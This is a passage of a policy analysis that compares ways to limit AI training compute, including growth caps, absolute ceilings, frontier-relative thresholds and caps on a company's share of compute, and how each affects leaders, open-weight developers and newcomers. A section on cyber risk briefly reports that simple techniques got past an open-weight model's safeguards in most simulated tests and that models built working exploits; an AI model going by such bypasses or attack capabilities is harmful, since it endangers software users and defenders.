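A cap could widen the gap in months while leaving the gap in capability unchanged. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment

closed task length / open task length = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

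By the estimate used earlier for leaders, under a 58% cap on both training and experiments, the length of tasks models can handle would take three times as long to double, or 16.5 months. If closed models could still handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, open models would be 13 months behind. Journalists could then report that the gap in months had tripled, though customers would see no change in relative quality. If open models instead stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio of task lengths would fall to 1.2.

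By Epoch AI's rough estimates, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, used about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1. Yet Raschka puts R1 only 130 days behind the closed frontier at release. Compute takes 17 months to grow tenfold if it grows fivefold a year, and five years if it grows 58% a year. Better methods and copying made up for most of R1's compute gap. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that the training compute gap between open and closed models had grown, while the lag in capability had stayed roughly constant.

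To tell whether a cap was helping open-weight developers, a regulator would therefore need all three measures. Lag in months is the easiest to misread because it grows even when nothing changes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4. Twenty-nine days later, it was 93 days behind.

### Growing towards the limit

In the four-developer example, the open-weight developer starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and catches up after 2.5 years under a shared growth cap. A cap based on its own baseline restricts it immediately, allowing it 16 units in the first year instead of 40.

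Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can make up part of that shortfall. It takes little data by the standards of the field. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation.

A student model's size limits how much it can learn. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the student with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science and the one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1 itself. Copied answers also can't fully replace large-scale training by trial and error, which developers need to do themselves to make a model reason well in many settings.

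Suppose distillation makes the open-weight developer's compute go four times as far, in line with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, so its 10 units are equivalent to 40. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year for everyone, the developer is a little under five months behind the leader without a cap and about seven months behind under an own-baseline cap. The lag without a cap is close to the four-month average that Epoch AI measured in the first months of 2026. If the developer did not use distillation, it would be 11 months behind with no cap and 19 months behind under the cap.

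Under a shared cap, distillation brings the open-weight developer level with the leader after about a year, when it has 40 units of compute and the leader has 158. It then has nothing stronger to copy. Its compute keeps growing for another year and a half until it reaches the common limit, but this growth only replaces the help it got from distillation. So a cap that slows the closed models also makes distillation less useful, and sooner if the leaders keep their best models to themselves. They would have more reason to do so, since a slower frontier gives rivals longer to copy each model before a better one replaces it, but they would lose the revenue from selling access.

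### Free models and paid ones

According to Mozilla, on September 1, 2026, the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. Many customers still pay for the best closed models. The newsletter Interconnects attributes this to those models continuing to make more valuable tasks possible, even though costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a given task.

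A cap changes how long that advantage lasts. Mozilla's figures imply that when closed models can handle tasks of about 12 hours, open models can handle about seven. Without a cap, open models reach 12 hours about four months later. If an own-baseline cap kept the ratio between the two task lengths the same, they would take 13 months. Closed developers could then charge for those tasks without free competition for about three times as long. Under a shared cap, the range of tasks that only closed models can do would shrink and eventually disappear, at least where the gap comes from compute.

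Customers would gain most from that. An open-weight developer can sell access to its own model, but a permissive licence lets any cloud company do the same, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model.

The developer might also stop publishing its weights. Epoch AI describes companies that have switched in each direction. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but Meta later backed away from them. Baidu moved towards open models after the success of DeepSeek-R1. A developer well behind the frontier has good reason to publish, because few people would pay for its model. If a shared cap let it catch up, it would have a model worth selling and less reason to publish. An own-baseline cap might keep more developers behind the frontier, and so keep more of them publishing.

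### Whose allowance pays for further training

Anyone can continue to train a published model, so a growth cap has to specify whose allowance the extra compute counts against. The three obvious options are to count it against the original developer's allowance, to count it against the modifier's, or to count all the compute ever used to train the model, including the original developer's, against the modifier's.

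Suppose the open-weight developer publishes its 10-unit model and the new entrant, whose baseline is 1 unit, wants to improve it. In the first year of a 58% cap, the entrant could add:

| Who pays | Own-baseline cap | Shared growth cap |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | 6 units | 148 units |
| The modifier, for added compute only | 1.6 units | 158 units |
| The modifier, for all compute in the model's history | none | 148 units |

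Counting the compute used to modify a model against the original developer's allowance makes the developer responsible for what strangers do. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that the model library Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. Even at 0.01% each, 80,000 modifications would add up to eight times the compute of the original run. If the regulator added them together, a developer could protect its allowance only by not publishing its weights, and a rival could deliberately use up the allowance by modifying a published model.

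Counting the extra compute against the modifier's cap is fairer, and European law already takes a similar approach. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification. If the original developer does the extra training, the Commission regards the result as the same model, however much compute is added.

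That threshold determines who has to write documentation, though, and under a growth cap it would let modifiers add compute that doesn't count against their allowance. If a developer published a 100-unit model, the entrant could add 33 units, over 20 times the limit set by its own baseline. Modifiers could also build on each other's versions. If each added a third to the compute of the version before it, five in a row would produce a model with about four times the original compute.

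Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower threshold of 15%, counting all modifications together, which would stop the relay. They derive it from a published scaling law in which 14.4% more training compute reduces a model's error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably tell from noise. They were concerned about developers who split one large training run into a small run and a long fine-tune to stay under a reporting threshold. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed line of 3×10²⁵ FLOP for modifications of the largest models. That is 6% of Grok 4's training compute, and the percentage would shrink as models grew.

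No compute threshold catches every important change. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) says that cheap modifications can still increase risk. It also considers regulating whoever controls the weights, but warns that this could seem to penalise open models unfairly. GLM-5.3 shows how much can change after pre-training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and every gain came from later training. Because GLM-5.2 was already public, another company with the right data and enough chips could have tried the same thing. Neither company's later training would count as growth under a cap that covered only pre-training.

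Counting all the compute in a model's history closes these gaps. If each developer's cap is based on its own past training, this rule also prevents small developers from building on published models. It works well under a shared cap, because anyone may improve a published model until its total compute reaches the common limit, regardless of how much they have trained before. Counting only added compute would be worse under a shared cap, because two developers who each used a full allowance could build a model with twice the permitted total.

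The counting problem therefore mostly affects own-baseline caps. A shared cap would still need reliable records of each model's history, which outsiders often have to estimate. The Commission has a fallback limit for modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate the original figure. For the most capable class of models, this limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of what the ordinary rule would allow for a model the size of Grok 4.

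### The dispute over exemptions

In July 2026 the investor David Sacks, who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, was among those who said that closed labs want rules that would remove their open competition. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues that restricting one company's model doesn't control the capability. It gives the example of June, when the Commerce Department shut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over cyber risks. The next day, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 at about a fifth of the price of leading American models. The essay also says that open software such as Linux is more secure because so many people can inspect it.

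The suspicion about motives has some force against an own-baseline cap, which would protect closed leaders from open-weight rivals, as predicted in the entrenchment argument. It has much less force against a shared cap, and it does not justify exempting open-weight developers. An exempt developer growing fourfold a year would pass the capped leader after 2.5 years and have 640 units to the leader's 398 after three. Anyone could then download the largest model in the world. Closed developers would also have a reason to claim the exemption by promising to publish, then delay publication while they used the model themselves.

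The EU's exemption for open-source models is much narrower. It removes some documentation duties and the duty to appoint a European representative, and it ends once a model poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap could copy this and exempt only small open models. They wouldn't need the exemption under a shared cap, and it wouldn't help them for long under an own-baseline cap, because Inkling, which is well short of the frontier, already took slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

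Those who oppose exemptions fear that published models will give everyone dangerous abilities before defenders are ready. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which was similarly good at building complete cyberattacks. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but it isn't the only organisation to have found such abilities. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

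It is less clear whether this amounts to a disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, but he was nervous about it after a wave of critical vulnerabilities that people called "Black October". Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and the Firefox attack works only if the victim visits a malicious website. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July, US and UK government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 couldn't achieve the most severe outcome on any of 41 hacking tasks, while the best closed models, with safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. That result was reassuring only until GLM-5.3 came out a month later.

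A cap changes how much time defenders have before open-weight models gain a dangerous ability that closed models already have. In the earlier example, where the ability takes 398 units of training compute, the leader reaches it 1.7 years before the open-weight developer if there is no cap. Under an own-baseline cap, the gap is five years. Under a shared cap, both reach it after three years, so defenders get no such time. People who worry mainly about published models therefore have a reason to prefer the own-baseline cap, which open-weight developers should dislike most.

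A delay before publication could restore some of that time under a shared cap. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for safety reasons, and that a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI called this the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a decision that way. Delays would set open-weight developers back less under a cap. If a model matches the largest run when it is trained, six months later it has half the frontier's compute when the frontier grows fourfold a year, but 79% when growth is 58% a year.

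### Chinese developers

The best open-weight models come from China, so an American cap would bind Amazon but not leading open-weight developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu. An own-baseline cap would be the worst version for American open-weight developers because it would limit their growth to 58% a year from the start, while Chinese developers could grow as fast as they could get chips. That may not be very fast, since China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

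A government can regulate foreign developers through its market. The European Commission applies its rules to any model that a company offers in the EU, wherever the company is. If the developer has clearly excluded Europe, whoever builds the model into a product there takes on the duties instead. But a compute cap limits training, which the foreign developer has already done and a domestic user can't undo. Applying the cap through the market would amount to banning the use of foreign models above the limit. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

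The counting rule would then determine whether American companies could build on Chinese models. Suppose a Chinese developer starts with 10 units of compute and grows 2.5-fold a year. After three years it publishes a model trained with 156 units, well below the shared limit of 398, so an American company could continue training it even if all the compute in its history counted. If the Chinese developer grew fourfold a year, the model would take 640 units. If all of that counted, the American company couldn't legally train it further, though its foreign competitors could.

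Under an own-baseline cap that counted only added compute, an American newcomer limited to 4 units could start from that free 156-unit model, which took nearly 40 times as much compute as the newcomer could use itself. This way around the cap would last only as long as Chinese companies kept publishing their models. Alibaba has already shown signs of moving towards closed releases, according to Epoch AI, and a newcomer that relied on Chinese models would have too small an allowance to train a replacement.

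## Absolute ceilings

An absolute ceiling needs no baseline year, so a newcomer may train as large a model as anyone else. The effect on the leaders depends on where the ceiling is set. They lose their advantage in compute if it is above today's largest models, but can keep that advantage permanently if it is below them.

### The proposed levels

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes the highest ceiling of the main proposals in the appendixes to his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would allow at most 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it, which is the full speed of about 100,000 H100s. No model had used that much training compute when he chose the limit. The limits are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre doubts that limits this high would prevent dangerous AI of roughly human level, and relies on legal liability and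 licensing for that.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a much stricter limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size costs about $1 million, and Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives two reasons for setting the limit so low. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, so the world should stop early. The agreement would also take a year or two to come into force, and by then better methods would have made a model trained with that much compute more capable.

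An earlier draft treaty would set the same limit and regulate everything above 10²¹ FLOP. It treats compute as an imperfect stand-in for capability, so governments would review the limit at least once a year.

The proposals also differ on models that already exceed the limit:

| Proposal | Training limit (FLOP) | Oversight starts at | Existing models above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Nobody may deploy them |
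| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Anyone may use them, with up to 10²³ FLOP of further training |
| Earlier draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | Nobody may use or possess them |

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the largest training runs now exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating from Grok 4 puts them near 5×10²⁷, five times the limit. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A reply to the post points out that the statement covers only most of this year's Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Aguirre's count for a distilled model includes its teacher's compute, so a developer could also break the limit without a single run of that size.

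### A ceiling above the frontier

If the ceiling is above the frontier, leaders reach it first and everyone else who can pay reaches it eventually. A shared growth cap has much the same winners, except among developers that grow slowly. For example, an open-weight developer that starts with 10 units and can grow only 40% a year never reaches a limit that rises by 58% a year, but it reaches a fixed ceiling of 300 units after about ten years.

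A fixed ceiling also gets cheaper to reach. At Grok 4's training cost per FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1 billion. If chips keep improving at the present rate, that run will cost about $140 million after five years and less than $20 million after ten. Under a 58% growth cap starting at the same level, the largest permitted run would cost $1.4 billion after five years and $1.9 billion after ten. Universities and small start-ups could therefore eventually afford the largest permitted runs under a fixed ceiling, while only rich companies could afford them under a growth cap. A leader whose advantage lies in chips would lose that advantage for as long as the ceiling stayed fixed.

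### A ceiling below the frontier

A ceiling below the frontier stops rivals from training anything as large as the leaders' existing models. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, SpaceXAI could go on selling Grok 4, while a newcomer could train with only a five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the newcomer would need nearly six years to match Grok 4. But the agreement also bans research on better methods and could last for decades, so the newcomer might never catch up. Even an own-baseline cap is better for rivals, because they can eventually reach the leader's present size.

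Newcomers couldn't easily use a clever idea to compete either, because any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list.

The draft exempts old models because governments can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, many of them open-weight. Governments can stop large modifications, so the draft limits further training to 10²³ FLOP. For a model like Inkling, that is enough to train on about 400 billion tokens, roughly 1% of its original training data, so owners could keep old models fairly up to date.

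Those published models limit what the leaders gain. A newcomer can't train a rival to the best closed model, but it can adapt the best open-weight one, which was about three months behind in December 2026. A ceiling would roughly freeze that gap. Closed developers could then charge extra only for those three months of progress, and competition among cloud companies would hold down the price of everything older. The developers in the worst position would be fast followers that had bought the chips for a record-size training run but hadn't yet done it.

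Exempting old models also gives developers a reason to rush. If negotiations take two years while training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest exempt model will have used 25 times as much compute as the largest model when negotiations began. More models will be exempt, too. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

Withdrawing existing models above the ceiling would remove the leaders' advantage. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below the existing maximum. That treaty required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, but their own draft leaves existing models above the limit in service. Aguirre's proposal and the earlier proposed AI treaty are closer to the naval example. Under them, leaders would lose their best products and have to compete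 with everyone else at the common limit. Developers of closed models would be affected most, because their models run in known data centres, while downloaded copies of open models could be anywhere. Leaders would surely fight such a rule much harder than one that protected what they had already built.

### Better methods under a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues assume that methods improve threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years would achieve as much as a run of about 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP today, which is half the compute used to train Grok 4.

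A ceiling may therefore only delay dangerous AI, and it delays the leaders most. Suppose the dangerous level takes 3,000 units with today's methods, which is ten times the ceiling in the four-developer example. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year for everyone, and each developer's compute can grow fourfold, they reach that level after:

| Rule | Leader | Fast follower | Open-weight developer | New entrant |
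|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.4 years | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Ceiling of 300 units | 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |

The tenfold margin delays the leader by ten months and the follower by three. It doesn't delay the other two, because they become dangerous before they reach the ceiling.

A low ceiling would slow progress more than the table suggests if many methods do little, or even harm, in small runs, a possibility discussed by Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

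A ceiling could also push researchers to use compute more efficiently. Some critics suspect that today's methods are wasteful because developers with a growing supply of chips have had little reason to look for difficult ways to save compute. Sceptics reply that companies are already looking for them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pre-training to a chip shortage and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. This is consistent with the critics' view, though the shortage may not have caused the discovery.

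The ban on research is meant to keep the ceiling enforceable. Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s, since 16 of them would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. But if research made training three times as efficient each year, then after two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 do now. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

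backslashN worries that unmonitored chips may already be enough. About 20,000 H100s could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000. With threefold progress, the number of chips needed would fall to 10,000 in eight months and to 1,000 in under three years. By then, small groups willing to break the law could train what only large companies can train today.

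Regulators could lower the ceiling as methods become more efficient, and all three proposals allow for that. This would favour developers with the best secret methods, because the rest would lose compute without the efficiency gains that were supposed to make up for it.

### Overhang and the end of a limit

Chips and methods left unused under a limit could allow a very large jump when the limit ends. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, it could do 10²⁷ FLOP in about a week.

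Lifting a limit benefits whoever has the most spare chips. Suppose each of the four developers keeps buying chips as if there were no rule and uses the surplus to serve customers. If the rule ends after three years, they can immediately multiply their largest runs by:

| Rule that ends | Leader | Fast follower | Open-weight developer | New entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling of 300 units | 21 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
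| Shared growth cap of 58% | 16 | 4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Own-baseline cap of 58% | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

A ceiling makes developers' models equal in size but doesn't limit their stocks of chips, so when it ends, the leader regains its fourfold lead over the follower in a single training run. Followers keep their gains only if they used the time under the ceiling to win customers or acquire more chips.

A newcomer with money could benefit by renting spare chips from owners other than the frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Among countries, the United States would gain most, because it has far more AI compute than China. China would therefore have a reason to keep a ceiling in place, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would let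 it do so, because raising the limit requires both countries' consent.

Developers might not make the whole jump. They could catch up with where they would have been or only resume growing at the old rate, but the outcome would probably be somewhere in between. A company learns from each large training run how to do the next, so a tenfold leap would go worse without a smaller run first. The company's researchers would also have had weaker models to help them in the intervening years. But even a partial jump could rush developers through the most dangerous levels of capability, where safety researchers need time most.

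One remedy is to limit the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's governing council restrict yearly production to replacements and modest expansion. The other remedy is a limit that rises. If the world's computing capacity grows by a factor s each year, then capacity relative to the limit grows each year by

s / (1 + g)

With s at 2.5, the recent growth rate of chip sales, capacity relative to the limit changes over five years as follows:

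| Yearly rise in the limit | Capacity relative to the limit after five years |
|---|---|
| None (absolute ceiling) | 98 times the starting level |
| 58% | 10 times |
| 100% | 3 times |
| 150% | Unchanged |

A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* wanted a cap slightly above the growth rate of hardware. The commenter reasoned that AI was moving from a small share of the world's computing to a large one, and that after that it could grow only as fast as computing in general, so the cap only needed to slow the shift. Another reader replied that the target of 58% a year is already faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

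But the number of chips is also growing, so a cap that only exceeds Moore's law would still build up overhang. A 58% cap would avoid overhang if spending on chips stopped growing, but at present growth rates the cap would have to be at least 150%. A cap that high would hardly restrict leading developers once their share of the world's chips stopped rising, so a cap that holds developers back for long will almost inevitably create some overhang.

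Lifting the ceiling gradually can still prevent a jump in training compute, provided developers obey the rising limit. If the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling began rising by 58% a year, it would take 13.5 years to reach the compute used to train Grok 4. At 150% a year, it would take just under seven. During those years, the owners of exempt models would keep their advantage in scale.

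## Rules tied to a frontier reference level, a share of compute or a waiting period

Growth caps and ceilings both set a maximum size for a training run. The frontier AI laws already in force are milder and use compute to decide who must meet safety duties. Several plans from 2026 instead limit how a company divides up its chips, or how soon it may use a new model in its own research.

Leicht sorts pacing rules into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates block further development until a company meets a safety standard. Speed limits restrict how much progress is allowed at a time. A 58% yearly cap on compute growth is an input limit rather than a speed limit, because better methods can raise capability faster than compute grows. Leicht thinks lasting pacing would have to combine all three types in sequence.

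### Duties near the frontier

A frontier-reference rule doesn't limit compute by itself. It picks out the developers that some other rule applies to, usually a safety gate or a reporting duty, by how close they are to the frontier. If M(t) is the largest run so far and d is a distance in OOMs, the rule applies to a new model with training compute C when

C ≥ M(t) × 10^(−d)

In the four-developer example, a distance of half an OOM puts the line at 32 units, so only the leader has duties. A distance of one OOM puts the line at 10 units, so the follower and the open-weight developer have duties too. If all four developers grow fourfold a year, the same ones stay covered at either distance, and the entrant never reaches the line. With a line fixed at 100 units, the entrant would reach it after 3.3 years.

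A growth cap changes which developers are near the frontier. Under a shared growth cap of 58% a year, the entrant comes within a factor of ten of the leader after 2.5 years, while an own-baseline cap keeps it a hundredfold behind. A training run of a given size also stays near the frontier more than three times as long with 58% yearly growth as with fivefold yearly growth, so a small developer would have to wait much longer to train a model of that size without the duties that apply near the frontier.

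### How many models each line catches

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds and thresholds that move with the largest training run. They expected the total compute used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and past growth in training compute (6.3-fold). They assigned 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models that are released. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90% of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, including the largest run's share of the year's training compute, which ranged from 5% to 50%.

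| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total to date | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total to date | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, total to date | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Within 0.5 OOMs of the largest run, new that year | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 3–17 |
| Within 1 OOM, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |
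| Within 1.5 OOMs, new that year | 20 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 11–55 |

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the first three rows are cumulative and the last three count each year separately. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median gives about 34 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028, compared with 15 within one order of magnitude of the largest run. That is still more than twice as many, and the gap is growing.

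The steady numbers in the lower rows also result largely from the method. Kumar and Manning measure every model against the year's largest, so growth in total compute mostly cancels out. The forecast holds only if the distribution of model sizes keeps its shape, and a shared growth cap would change that shape by bunching followers at the limit. Even without a cap, the counts have varied more than the medians. The database contains 19 models within one OOM of the largest run in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, while the method gives a median of nine for each year. All three counts fall inside the 90% intervals, but the method was based partly on data from those years.

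Followers and newcomers should prefer a threshold that moves with the frontier, since a fixed one will eventually cover each of them. Kumar and Manning point out that whether they deserve this relief depends on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't lose that ability when another company trains a bigger model. For cyberattacks, relative position matters more, because defenders may already have a stronger model.

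### Fixed lines in law

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. More developers cross the compute threshold every year as chips get cheaper. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run costs about $100 million.

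The revenue test protects newcomers. A start-up with $2 billion from investors could pay for 20 such runs before it had any customers, and it would be exempt from the strictest rules however capable its models were. So would an open-weight developer that earns little from its models. If a growth cap used the same two tests, it would bind Anthropic and OpenAI but leave a rich newcomer free to overtake them, at least until its revenue reached the threshold.

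Other states have largely copied California. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and set a minimum compute cost of $100 million, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also match California's language. The EU combines a fixed compute threshold with a comparison to the most advanced models. It presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Thinking Machines Lab could try that argument for Inkling.

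California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how the wording of a fixed threshold can favour different developers over time. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two versions of the bill. The May 2024 version also covered any model that should perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2024. If training methods became 2.8 times as efficient each year, that clause would have covered models trained with only about 6×10²³ FLOP after five years, including those of small newcomers. The final version dropped the clause and required a training cost above $100 million. If chips kept improving at the present rate, $100 million would buy about seven times as much compute after five years, so the cost threshold would have exempted ever larger training runs.

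A fixed threshold does let developers know beforehand, from a run's estimated compute, whether the rule will apply. A moving threshold needs regular updates. An agency can make them faster than a legislature, but courts can strike down an agency's definition on grounds that don't apply to a statute. Congress could write the formula into law and leave the yearly number to an agency. Maldonado would go further and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current.

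### Whose run sets the reference

Kumar and Manning sketch a rule in which the regulator notes the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. The duties apply to any model trained during that period that is at least a tenth as large. The threshold never falls, because the largest run to date can't shrink, so a developer that plans a run below the threshold won't later find itself above it.

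A single training run can make the line jump upwards, though. At the start of 2025 it would have been at about 5×10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. xAI's Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6×10²⁵ that spring. The rule would have covered a new model the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o (3.8×10²⁵ FLOP) by a wide margin in January, but no longer by summer.

Secrecy makes the reference level harder to set. Suppose the leader's best public model took 100 units of compute, but the leader has already trained an unreleased one with 400. If duties start one order of magnitude (OOM) below the public model, the line is at 10 units, and a follower that used 25 has duties. Measured from the unreleased model, the line is at 40 and the follower has none. The leader has duties either way, so its secrecy burdens only its rivals. Regulators could check companies' internal models. Lifland and colleagues want auditors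 to see how these models perform in tests, and Amodei's outline for legislation also covers internal training and use. But if the regulator publishes an exact line, anyone can multiply it by ten and learn the size of the leader's secret run. Rounding the line to the nearest half OOM would hide most of this information.

Ranking developers by compute can also give a different leader than ranking them by capability. A threshold half an order of magnitude below Grok 4's training compute would be 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, and by Anthropic's own account of its training compute, some of its models might fall below that. Measuring capability instead would fix this, but the rule's coverage would depend on whether the gap is measured in time or in benchmark points. A rule covering models up to six months behind the best one would include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 93 days behind, and just include Amazon's Ergo,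 which is 177 days behind. If a growth cap tripled those lags without changing the models' relative quality, neither would still be covered. Measuring the gap in benchmark points would avoid most of this problem.

If the leader stops training larger models, the line stops moving and smaller developers grow towards it. In the four-developer example with a distance of 1.5 OOMs, suppose the leader stops at 100 units and the others keep growing fourfold a year. The entrant reaches the line after ten months, which it would never have done if the leader had continued. The follower passes the leader after a year and becomes the new reference. The largest run is then 25 times the size of the entrant's, down from 100 times, so the entrant keeps its duties. About three and a half years after the leader stopped, a new model of 100 units would be exempt.

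Short pauses have little effect on the reference level. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had decided to postpone its next pre-training run. If that run were going to set the compute record, and record runs were growing fivefold a year, a six-week delay would leave the reference level about 17% lower than it would otherwise have been at that point.

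### A share of compute

A company's chips can train models, run experiments, serve customers or sit idle. Share rules limit the fraction of a company's compute that goes into improving AI capabilities, without limiting its total compute. Larsen and Dean give the example of a 15% cap starting in January 2027, which would cover any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also helps safety. Companies would log each job, convert compute from different chips into a common unit, classify the work and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

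If Fᵢ is developer i's total compute and s is the permitted share, the limit is

capabilities compute ≤ s × Fᵢ

A cap on the share of compute a company spends on capabilities has no baseline year or growth rate. A company that now spends 64% of its compute on capabilities, as in Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, would lose about three quarters of that compute on the first day. After that, its capabilities compute could grow as fast as its total compute. If the total grew fourfold a year, capabilities compute would return to its old level in about a year. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year, which they consider too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

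A growth cap, by contrast, restricts a leader little at first and more every year. If the leader would otherwise grow fourfold a year, a 58% cap leaves it with 40% of its uncapped compute after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. The 15% share leaves it with 23% throughout, as long as its fleet grows as before. The growth cap becomes stricter than the share after about 19 months.

A fast follower does well under a share rule because it can raise its limit by buying chips, which gives it more freedom to expand its compute than any growth cap would. Based on the fleets of late 2025, the rule would let OpenAI use the equivalent of 261,000 H100s for capabilities and Meta 150,000. Hyperion alone would add 555,000 to Meta's limit if Meta used the whole site for AI development and services.

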